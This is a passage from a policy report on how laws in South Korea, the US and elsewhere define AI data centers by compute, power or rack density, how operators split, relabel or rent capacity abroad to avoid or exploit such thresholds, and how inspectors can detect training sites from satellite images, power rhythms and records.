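| Rubin (2026) | 3.5 kW | 25,000 chips, 88 MW | 5,700 chips, 20 MW | 2,900 chips, 10 MW |

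The same threshold can therefore mean a 288 MW campus or a 10 MW hall, though some of these readings are more realistic than others. When the A100 was new, developers trained nearly all large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek later used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic in training V3, and training with 4-bit numbers is newer still. But the order counted any integer or floating-point operation, so a company could have had to report a cluster because of a 4-bit speed it never used.

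The last two rows show why a regulator can't avoid the problem by sticking to one bit length. On 16-bit numbers, Rubin needs almost as many megawatts as the B200. NVIDIA improved efficiency mostly for shorter numbers, so an official who tracked only 16-bit speed would conclude that efficiency had nearly stopped improving.

TPP, the export-control score, handles this better because it uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second equals a TPP of 1.6 billion. Reaching that score takes as many A100s, H100s or B200s as the 16-bit column shows, but only about 11,400 Rubins, which need 40 MW.

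As chips improve, a fixed TPP threshold covers smaller and smaller installations. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million TPP. Reaching that would have taken 2,400 A100s and about 2.2 MW of power, but it takes 86 Rubins and 0.3 MW. One Vera Rubin rack provides 84% of the total, so if the next generation is at least 20% faster per rack, a single rack will reach a threshold that was written for clusters.

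### How much computing fits in 5 MW

South Korea's drafters chose power partly to avoid that result, but the chips that fit within their 5 MW threshold have changed a great deal:

| Year | Accelerator | Number in 5 MW | Total TPP | Compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A100 | 5,600 | 28 million | 1 |
| 2023 | H100 | 3,600 | 57 million | 2.0 times |
| 2025 | B200 | 2,500 | 90 million | 3.2 times |
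| 2026 | Rubin | 1,400 | 200 million | 7.2 times |

Nothing in the last two columns affects the grid, because the hall needs the same connection in every row. A power threshold could still lose some of its meaning if the local network grew or the usual size of a data center changed, but both happen over many years.

The last column matters a lot for security. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, the A100s would need about four and a half years to do the 10²⁶ calculations used to train a recent leading model. The Rubins could do it in less than four months on 8-bit numbers if they also reached 40%, which is harder at lower precision. Even on 16-bit numbers, they would need less than a year and a half. A government could have correctly decided in 2022 that a 5 MW site was too small to worry about, but that decision would be wrong today.

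A regulator could lower the threshold to about 0.7 MW, which would cover the same total TPP as 5 MW did in 2022. But if regulators measured a site's total IT power, the lower threshold would also include any company with 90 ordinary racks. They could avoid that by counting only accelerator racks, as South Korea does.

A threshold counted in cards becomes outdated even faster. The 10,000 cards in China's draft export controls would have a combined TPP of 50 million if they were A100s and 1.4 billion, 28 times as much, if they were Rubins. Newer cards do more work partly because they are bigger and use more power, so a limit in megawatts restricts some of the growth that a limit in cards allows.

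Better software lets developers do more with the same amount of computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace held after October 2023, a developer would now need about one twenty-seventh as much computing as it did then for the same result.

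Whether a threshold should rise or fall as technology improves depends on its purpose, though the usual view is that it must rise. A government that wants reports only from the few leading developers has to keep raising its number, because more companies pass it every year. A government worried about a particular ability, such as help with designing a weapon, has a reason to lower its number. Biden's order didn't specify which purpose its 10²⁰ threshold served, so nobody could have determined from the text alone whether to raise or lower it.

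### Twenty kilowatts per rack

The physical test in S. 4214 relies partly on racks of 20 kW or more. That figure was close to the real dividing line when the A100 was the standard training chip. A rack with four of NVIDIA's eight-GPU A100 servers drew up to 26 kW, while a rack with three stayed just under 20 kW. Four H100 servers drew up to 41 kW. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs reaches 132 kW, according to Introl's *High-Density Racks*, and a Vera Rubin rack can reach 227 kW, more than eleven times the bill's threshold.

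The power density of ordinary racks has changed much less, at least in the Uptime Institute's surveys. The average was a little over 8 kW per rack in 2020, and in 2026 it was 7.8 kW excluding the few densest sites. On those figures, the gap has grown so wide that almost any threshold between 20 and 100 kW would separate new AI racks from typical ones. But if AFCOM's average of 27 kW is right, the average rack already meets the bill's density condition.

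A legislature could raise the threshold to 100 kW per rack, but that would exempt older AI data centers, including every hall full of H100s at 41 kW per rack, even though those halls can still train models. It would also exempt new AI data centers whose owners spread the servers out. A low threshold, however, gradually takes in ordinary data centers.

Density forecasts are also a poor guide for setting a threshold in advance. In an article updated in December 2025, Introl forecast that Blackwell Ultra and Rubin racks would reach 250 to 900 kW by 2026 or 2027. The Vera Rubin rack came in just under 250 kW. The Vietnamese company USDC advises planners to think in megawatts of IT load instead of numbers of racks, which is sensible for regulators too.

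Even a power threshold can become outdated as racks draw more power. South Korea's 250 kW minimum for smaller facilities would have required about ten full racks of A100 servers, but a single Vera Rubin rack now draws just under that amount. The drafters didn't want one rack to qualify a building, so they may soon have to raise the minimum.

### How long revisions take

Several kinds of officials can revise a threshold, and their records differ:

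| Method | Example | Time in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a company | US limits on the H20, April 2025 | Immediate for the company that got the letter |
| Ministerial notice | South Korea's rules for grid assessments | Still unfinished about six months after the law took effect in June 2024 |
| Presidential decree | South Korea's criteria for AI data centers | Nearly nine months planned, from June 18, 2026 to March 10, 2027 |
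| US agency rule without prior comment | Chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023 | A year between versions |
| US agency rule after public comment | Cluster reporting under Biden's order | Unfinished after almost 15 months |

South Korea's notice on grid assessments ran late, even though a ministerial notice should be the country's quickest formal way to make a rule. A ministry can issue one on its own authority. *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), the government manual for drafting laws from 법제처, explains that the constitution requires bills and presidential decrees to go before the cabinet. Asia Business Daily's *Evaluation from Establishment to Employment and Finance* reported that officials rewrote the grid notice and announced it again after companies warned that it would stifle the data center industry.

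The science ministry has moved toward the slower method for its own threshold. Its September draft left the exact figure for large facilities to a notice from the minister, according to 최. The November draft puts 5 MW in the decree itself, according to 박. Changing that figure would take a new draft, another public comment period, legal review and a cabinet meeting. This makes the threshold slower to update, but also harder to change without warning developers.

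In South Korea, every figure in the definition decreased within eleven weeks, far less time than it takes to build a data center. Such a change can decide whether a project is exempt from the grid assessment, which can take up to 150 days under the time limits 한 reports.

Revisions can also make a rule stricter after a developer has applied. The climate ministry is raising the pass mark in the grid assessment for data centers in the Seoul region from 70 points to 75. *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* (이, 2026) reports that the new mark will apply even to projects that applied before the change and are still awaiting a result. The industry objects that the government is singling it out. The late change seems a more serious problem than the singling out, because a developer who planned for 70 points can't easily redesign a project after submitting it.

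Even a fixed threshold leaves it unclear how to treat a site that grows in stages. Suppose an operator opens an 8 MW hall with 3 MW of accelerator racks and adds more accelerators as customers arrive. At first AI has 38% of the IT power, so the hall doesn't qualify. It will qualify when the accelerators reach 4 MW, or 50%. *AI 데이터센터 구축 문턱 낮아진다…업계 기대 속 남은 과제는* (한, 2026) reports that companies say the November draft makes investment easier to plan, but they still want clearer rules on notifications and permits for this kind of expansion.

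### Fixed numbers or adjustable ones

The best argument for a fixed number is that everyone can plan around it. A bank can lend against a permit if it knows the rule will be the same when the building opens. Fixed numbers also give companies fewer chances to lobby. Companies asked South Korea's ministry for lower thresholds and got them, and each later revision would give them another chance to ask for changes. A fixed number is also simpler to apply. A small county can enforce "10 MW" without hiring an engineer to keep track of chip generations.

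Supporters of adjustable numbers can point to a 1997 law that made a computing threshold hard to change. It required US exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to about fifty countries, including China and Russia. The president could raise the limit only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. In 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the limit, and advertised it as a weapon. President Clinton had already announced a higher limit, but the waiting period lasted until January 2000. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days, and by 2002 the limit was 190,000 million operations per second, 95 times the original.

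A schedule written into the law could combine the two approaches, for example by raising a TPP threshold by a set percentage every year. Builders would know the figures in advance, and officials wouldn't have to negotiate each one. But efficiency improves unevenly. Computing power per megawatt doubled from the A100 to the H100, rose by about 60% with the B200 and then more than doubled with Rubin. A schedule based on the first step would have set the threshold too high in 2025, and one based on the second would set it too low now.

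Fixed numbers suit grid rules much better than security rules. A legislature can safely write 50 MW into a law about substations, because a megawatt will measure the same load on the grid in ten years. A computing threshold belongs in an agency rule with a date for its next review, and the underlying law should specify whether the threshold is meant to follow the leading developers or to catch AI systems with a given ability.

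Officials could give builders some protection from revisions by judging each project against the threshold in force when its owner filed the construction notice. That works for parking, permits and grid connections, which depend on the building. It would be a mistake for computing power, because an owner who registered a 5 MW hall of A100s in 2022 could replace them with Rubins and have seven times the computing power under the old approval.

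## How operators stay outside the line, or claim to be inside it

An owner can cross a threshold by accident when replacing old chips with new ones, but can also plan around it from the start. A moratorium such as S. 4214, or the lost tax deduction in S. 5054, gives an AI company a reason to make its building look ordinary. Other companies have a reason to make theirs look like AI data centers, because they could then get South Korea's grid exemption or the faster reviews under Executive Order 14318. Moving the threshold doesn't solve both problems, since a low one makes it hard for an AI site to avoid a ban but easy for a cloud site to qualify for a subsidy.

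Some avoidance is well documented. NVIDIA designed chips to fit the export thresholds, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that they couldn't import. Most rules that define an AI data center as a building are still bills or are too new to have a record of avoidance, so the best evidence on splitting and relabeling comes from older thresholds in energy and tax law.

### Dividing a project or sizing it to fit

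In California, companies have proposed data centers just under a regulatory limit. The state's Energy Commission licenses thermal power plants of 50 MW or more, and it treats a data center's backup diesel generators as a power plant. It can exempt a project from full licensing if the capacity is no more than 100 MW. Around 2020, Equinix proposed a data center in San Jose, Great Oaks South, with a maximum load of 99 MW, and CyrusOne proposed one in Santa Clara with 96.5 MW. Staying under the limit was legal, and the sizes don't prove a motive, though the limit is the obvious explanation for the 99 MW figure.

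The pattern is clearer among English solar farms. A farm above 50 MW needed the national government's consent, which is slower and more expensive to get than a local council's. Developers proposed so many 49.9 MW farms that the government raised the limit to 100 MW at the end of 2025.

American wind developers went further and split their projects. A 1978 law requires utilities to buy power from small renewable plants, and Idaho offered standard prices to plants averaging up to 10 MW. Developers divided large wind farms into 10 MW pieces to get those prices, until the state cut the limit for wind and solar to 100 kW. Federal rules had treated plants more than a mile apart as separate, but FERC changed this in 2020. Commonly owned plants still count as one if they are within a mile of each other, but they are now automatically separate only if they are more than ten miles apart. At distances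 in between, an opponent can try to prove that they are one plant.

Nobody appears to have documented the same behavior under the new data center laws. FSU College of Law notes that the boundaries of Florida's 50 MW rule may matter to developers structuring a project with several entities, buildings, parcels or phases, but this is a prediction about what lawyers will look at. For example, a developer might build 40 MW now and 40 MW in three years, and argue that each phase has its own "anticipated" peak.

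Splitting work across several sites defeats some rules but not others, depending on the rule's purpose. Florida can ignore a company's sites in other cities because they burden other parts of the grid. But a moratorium on AI fails if a company does as much AI work at two sites as it would have done at one.

Of the building definitions, the one in S. 4214, a U.S. Senate bill, has the most thorough rule against splitting a data center to stay under the size minimum. It adds together all buildings and equipment on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" if the same entity or entities under common control own or operate them. It applies to buildings with one occupant or many. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the 20 MW minimum by putting two 15 MW halls on neighboring plots under two subsidiaries.

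The clause has two weak points. First, the bill doesn't define "control". A company with a 45% stake in the data center next door could argue that it controls neither the owner nor the site, although that argument would fail if the company also operated the racks there. The Secretary of Energy's quarterly reports would have to list the financial vehicles involved in running each AI data center, which would help officials trace ownership. But the reports would cover only sites that officials had already classified as AI data centers.

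Second, "otherwise connected" could mean connected by a private road or by an optical cable. Nearly every data center is connected to the internet, so a court would probably limit the phrase to physical connections like those implied by "contiguous" and "adjacent". The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers network connections by adding together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

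The table shows whether officials would count two halves of a project together under each rule.

| How the project is divided | S. 4214 | Florida SB 484 | US remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus, one owner | Yes | Yes, if the campus is a single location | Yes, if networked as one |
| Two subsidiaries of one company on neighboring plots | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if networked as one |
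| Two unrelated companies on neighboring plots | No | Probably not | Yes, if networked as one |
| Two sites 83 km apart, one owner, joined by optical fiber | Probably not | No | Yes, if networked as one |

Regulators can more easily prevent operators from dividing a site among several meters or phases. They can treat the site as one customer, as FERC suggested for PJM, or judge extensions by total contract power, as South Korea plans to do. But the reported conditions for the Korean exemption don't include a common-control clause, so two related companies might each claim it for 50 MW on neighboring plots.

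### An ordinary building first, accelerators later

A developer could also get approval for an ordinary data center and install accelerators after it opens. The conversions at Prince George and Denton show that a company can make the change within a couple of years. The owners converted those sites because AI customers pay more than Bitcoin mining earns. There is no sign that they were avoiding a rule about AI, so the use of conversion to get around a ban is only a prediction.

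S. 4214 would stop "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". Suppose a company finishes a 30 MW air-cooled hall with 8 kW racks, and a year later wants to add liquid cooling and GPUs. The company could argue that the hall is not an AI data center when the work begins, so the work doesn't upgrade one. The government would reply that the work creates a new AI data center and therefore counts as construction. The government's reading makes more sense, because otherwise companies could easily get around the moratorium.

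The bill's physical test also makes this plan more expensive. The test depends on what a site is "designed or equipped" to do, so a developer can't lay the pipes and heavy cables in advance and leave them unused. The hall has to be ordinary when it opens, and its owner must pay for a full refit later.

South Korea relies on the 30-day change notices that 박 describes. The ministry would learn from these that a site has replaced its accelerators with cloud servers, but by then the site may have been on the grid for years. The ministry could withdraw future benefits, but an exemption from a grid assessment would be hard to reverse once the substation is running.

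Financial benefits are easier to recover, as the United States already does with investment tax credits. An owner who stops using the property for the qualifying purpose in the first year repays the whole credit. The share to be repaid then falls by 20 percentage points a year, reaching zero after five years. The same schedule would suit a tax credit for AI data centers, since most companies keep their accelerators for about five years. It wouldn't work for a moratorium, which provides no benefit to recover.

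### Renting chips abroad

In the best-documented avoidance of this kind, Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips rented them in other countries and used them remotely. This was legal for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled exports of the chips, but it had decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

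In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 15 hard drives each, full of training data for an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, first through a subsidiary in Singapore and later through a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent. If each server held eight H100s, the rental came to 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold the United States set in November 2026.

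In the other case, the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought 32 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips for about $100 million, and INF Tech, a Shanghai company, arranged to use them. The racks held 2,304 GPUs with a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the new threshold.

INF Tech couldn't have bought the chips for a subsidiary in Jakarta. The license requirement applies worldwide to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). This restriction made renting more attractive.

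The bureau's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from circumventing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule requires a license to export or transfer chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from the listed countries, but it still doesn't regulate renting directly. US export law counts a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so a data center in Malaysia that takes on such a customer next year will need a license even if no chip moves. Morrison Foerster says this applies to whoever has the chips, including an owner who took no part in the original export.

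Data centers that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security says, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

The rule is limited because it depends on what the supplier knows. The bureau expects data centers and chip sellers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but the Malaysian company with an offshore parent shows how hard that can be. The bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them.

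The rule also counts TPP separately for each data center or linked group, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, with every operator under the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether officials might count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing they sell to such customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance advice, but it shows that the definition of "linked" will influence how companies build their networks.

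Finally, the rule is about overseas data centers and appears to leave out chips inside the United States, because a cloud company that installs them in Virginia doesn't export anything. In a statement supporting the Senate bill, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) makes the same complaint about the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, noting that it doesn't explicitly address remote access.

### What Congress has proposed

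The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists the bill's purpose as "to provide for control of remote access of items" under the 2018 law. The bill would give the bureau clear authority over renting but wouldn't ban any rentals itself. The bureau would still have to choose which customers, chips and quantities to control.

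The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still pending in Congress on July 30, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) came out, and it had apparently not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. The research group IAPS supports the idea but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A narrow definition would recreate the problem the bill is meant to solve, because a provider could sell the same computing power under a type of contract the definition doesn't cover.

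A lighter proposal is the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on June 26. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help a company that notices suspicious activity and worries about the legal risk of reporting it, but it would do little about a provider that prefers not to ask about its customers.

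### One training run at several sites

Developers already train models across several buildings. Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini describes training the largest version on accelerators in multiple data centers. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to a cluster that joins two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of optical fiber. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to cover that distance in fiber, a small part of a training step that lasts several seconds. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) connects the product to the limits on power, land and permits for large single sites.

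These companies split their clusters because one site didn't have enough room or power, not to hide them from a regulator. But the same techniques would help an operator stay under a limit for each site, and researchers have greatly reduced the networking they require. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of accelerators train separate copies of a small language model. Each group worked alone for hundreds of steps before they pooled their changes. The resulting model was as good as one trained the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication between groups.

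Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The computers were on three continents and came from 30 independent providers, with up to 112 H100s working at once. By the usual estimate, the run took 6 × 10²² calculations, about 1/1,700 of what a recent leading model needs. It shows that a developer can train a model on rented computers with no common owner, but not how well this works for the largest models.

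Under the remote-access rule, a single data center can provide 757 H100s without exceeding 12 million TPP. Training a recent leading model takes about 8,000 H100s for a year, so a company that split the training across unrelated data centers would need at least eleven of them, and more if the slow connections between them wasted computing time. Each would have enough memory for the full copy of the model it needs, since 757 H100s have 60 terabytes and even a model with a trillion parameters needs only around 16 during training.

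Officials could argue that the shared training job makes the eleven sites "linked", because they replicate data and work as one. But each operator would see only its own customer, and might have no reason to know about the other ten sites. A clause that counted all the computing power a customer rents, across all sites, would address this problem better than one about linked buildings. Operators would then have to report their large customers to a common register, which would also reveal a great deal about lawful businesses.

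### Claiming to be an AI data center

There is no well-documented case yet of an ordinary data center collecting a benefit meant for AI. South Korea's act, the most generous to small sites, doesn't take effect until March 2027. Its drafters expected operators to relabel ordinary data centers as AI data centers and, as 최 reports, added the share-of-power test to prevent this.

Research on a Chinese tax rule suggests that they were right to worry. China taxed companies at 15% instead of 25% if, among other conditions, they spent a high enough share of their sales on research and development. Reported research spending rose sharply, but *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu, 2021) estimates that 24% of it was administrative spending relabeled as research. The rest was real, so the rule did encourage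 some research. Like the Chinese rule, the Korean share test compares one category with a total and grants benefits above a fixed percentage.

Electrical equipment is harder to relabel than an accounting expense, but the draft decree measures the power a facility is *designed* to supply to AI racks. Suppose an operator wires 36 racks for 140 kW each, or 5 MW, and puts one server with eight H100s in each rack. The servers would draw about 0.4 MW. If officials counted every rack with an accelerator as an AI rack, the site would qualify by scale while using 7% of the power it claimed.

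Filling 36 racks at the price Indosat paid, about $3 million each, would cost over $110 million. A token installation of 288 older GPUs would cost a small fraction of that, though the operator would still have to pay for wiring and cooling. The ministry could prevent token installations by checking the meters on the AI racks a year or two after opening and requiring an average power draw of, say, half the design power. An honest operator with few customers in its first year might fail such a check, so the rule would need some flexibility.

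Splitting a facility can also help its owner overclaim. A building with 8 MW of IT power, 2 MW of it for accelerators, has an AI share of 25%, too low for the Korean test. If the owner registered the accelerator hall as a separate facility with 3 MW of IT power, its share would be 67%. This may be harmless if the benefits go only to that hall, since it really is for AI. It is a problem if the two halls share a grid connection and both avoid the assessment. A common-control clause would be useful in a subsidy as well as in a ban.

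Overclaiming is easier under the US executive order because the order relies on the developer's own forecast. A developer who later leases the space to an ordinary cloud company has already received the faster permit, and the order doesn't require the developer to report the change.

### Filing for power without building

Speculative applications are the one kind of overclaiming with strong evidence from data centers. KEPCO audited 1,001 applications for data center power received from January 2020 to February 2023 and found that 678 (68%) did not come from real users. Some applicants wanted the power allocation because it makes land more valuable. Speculators in some regions secured sites and electricity and then sold the project rights at a premium, according to the 전자신문 editorial *AIDC특별법, 시행령 보강 필수다* (2026).

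An exemption from the grid assessment could make this easier, because speculators would have one less review to pass. The editorial, published in September, objected that the law set no deadline for finishing construction and connecting to the grid. It called on local governments to refer deliberate delays for investigation.

The November draft's one-year deadline for starting construction addresses only part of the objection. A speculator could still fence off the land, dig a few foundations and stop. Developers also state the start date themselves, and the published summary of the draft mentions no penalty for missing it.

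Charging money discourages speculation more directly. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which helps officials find projects that developers have filed several times. AEP Ohio goes much further by requiring years of minimum payments for reserved capacity. This requirement works without any definition of AI, but it favors large companies, because a small developer with a real project may be unable to guarantee the payments.

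South Korea could add a completion deadline, but a developer may finish a building and then wait years for KEPCO to connect it. A fairer deadline would start on the day KEPCO can supply the power. A developer who hadn't installed the accelerators within two years of that day would lose the unused capacity to the next project in line.

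## What an inspector can observe

A deadline for installing accelerators works only if someone can check that the accelerators are there. The evidence ranges from satellite pictures, which anyone can buy, to readings from a sensor clamped around one chip's power cable. Evidence gathered outside the data center is cheap and hard to fake, but most of it is about the building rather than the computing. Officials can learn about the computing from evidence gathered inside, though they usually need the operator's help to get it.

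### Satellite images and permits

The best public example of inspection from outside is Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run chips specialized for AI and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart and don't need to be networked together.

A satellite can't photograph the chips, so analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the three together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three because its size depends on how much heat the computers produce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that it is also hard to conceal, since a large site needs massive chillers.

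To estimate power, the analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units. They estimate each unit's capacity from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Facility power is estimated as IT power multiplied by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. A count of seven Google cooling towers at one building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two 5.5-meter fans, gave an estimated total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

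Computing capacity is harder to estimate. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier, then calculates how many the IT power could run. Epoch's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. This calculation counts all the IT power as running AI servers. If some halls held ordinary cloud servers, the roof would look the same, and the estimate would be too high unless another source revealed them.

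The power estimates are accurate enough to rank sites but not to decide close cases. About 80% of the time, the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once wrongly estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Using several sources helps. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

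The database also has large gaps. Epoch estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 MW are missing. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Secret rental deals often hide who uses a site.

A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and their capacity, which can help indicate the site's size. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that air permits often list turbine models and capacities that are missing from press releases. But plans change, and many local governments don't put permits online. Generators are also becoming a weaker guide to size, because the largest AI data centers increasingly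 install much less backup power than they use at their peak.

A regulator could copy most of this work at modest cost, since some of the images are free and the rest are for sale. Its analysts would still need training. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images.

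### Power swings from synchronized training

A site's power draw reveals more about what its computers are doing. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains why the draw swings during training. Each GPU runs close to its maximum rated power while calculating. When the GPUs all stop to pool their results, power can fall almost to the idle level.

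In an ordinary data center, fluctuations in the power drawn by separate machines mostly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 servers each vary by about 1 kW. If they vary independently, the total varies by roughly 100 kW, because independent fluctuations add up in proportion to the square root of the number of machines. If they all vary together, the total varies by 10,000 kW, or 10 MW.

Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of a large training job on racks of H100 servers. The power swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from once every five seconds to three times a second.

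Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference doesn't create power patterns similar to those of training. NVIDIA has attributed large power swings to inference as well. Both can be right, because power demand at an inference site can rise sharply when requests arrive, without the rises repeating at a steady rhythm. A steady rhythm is therefore better evidence of training than the size of the swings.

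Even a steady oscillation in power draw doesn't prove that a site does AI work. In October 2024, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, saw one at a large cryptocurrency mine. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) compares two records of the event. Grid sensors that reported 30 times a second showed a swing of 25 MW at 7.5 Hz. A faster recorder at the same place showed the true values, 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The grid sensors were too slow to follow the oscillation, so it appeared at a falsely low frequency, and their filters halved its apparent size.

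*Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) apparently describes the same event. The oscillation began when the site's demand reached about 320 MW and faded as demand fell. This fits Chatterjee and colleagues' explanation that oscillations at data centers without AI training usually come from power electronics and their controls, and have little to do with the computing job.

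### Finding one large training run with a meter

A meter at the site's grid connection might be able to detect training from the rhythm of its power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. At one simulated site, a large training run used 90% of the power for AI work, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The comparison site had the same small jobs, but inference replaced the large run.

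The rhythm of a real training run drifts as parts overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that follows a moving frequency. It detected at least 96% of the training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. A billing meter that records 15-minute averages would average about 900 cycles of a one-second rhythm into each reading.

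A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine a whole day of recordings, which brings false alarms down to roughly one site in a thousand.

The method detects a repeating schedule, whatever causes it. The researchers warn that large batches of inference, or a non-AI program with a similar cycle, could also trigger it. Many scientific simulations exchange data at every step, so a weather center might look like a training site. Nobody has tested the detector on measurements from a real data center.

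### What smoothing does to the signal

Chatterjee and colleagues list limits that several grid operators have proposed for these swings. American Transmission Company, a utility, would keep repeated changes in a customer's demand below 25 MW within any five seconds, and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, would allow 10 MW. If the demand of a 100 MW training job dropped by 30% each time its GPUs synchronized, its operator would have to remove at least two thirds of the 30 MW swing to meet ERCOT's limit.

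Operators have several ways to smooth power swings. NVIDIA's GB200 systems can keep a GPU's power above a set floor even while it waits for data. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of maximum power on their recorded training job, where it added 10.5% to energy use. The GPUs' power could still vary by at least 20% of its maximum, which is too much for a 100 MW job if swings are limited to 10 MW. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a later design that adds energy storage inside the rack. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes using software to fill gaps in GPU activity with extra work, which the company has tested on real training jobs.

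A battery wastes less energy, because it charges when the GPUs pause and discharges when they calculate. Choukse and colleagues recommend putting batteries in the racks and combining them with smoothing on the GPUs. A meter at the site's grid connection then measures the power draw only after the batteries have smoothed it.

Well-designed smoothing therefore makes a training site look more like an inference site or a cloud region, even if its operator has nothing to hide, though a weaker rhythm may remain. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the equipment between the chips and the meter leaves the signal unchanged. When they simulated equipment that removed nearly all of the power swing close to the training rhythm, the detection rate fell to between 45% and 63%. A strong rhythm is a good reason to look more closely at a site, but a steady power draw doesn't rule out training, and it will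 become more common as more operators meet the new grid limits.

### Purchase, lease and cloud records

Records can show who owns the chips and who rents them, which a power meter cannot. A seller's invoice lists the model, quantity and buyer, so an inspector could quickly spot a token installation, such as 288 GPUs in racks wired for 5 MW. Shipping records link the chips to an address, although that may be a distributor's warehouse. Both records go out of date when the owner moves or resells the chips, so an inspector would also need to check the serial numbers in them against the machines on site.

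In a colocation building, each tenant's lease normally states how much power the tenant has reserved, and the landlord often meters how much the tenant uses. These records are good evidence of the tenant's size and rack density, but not of what the tenant computes.

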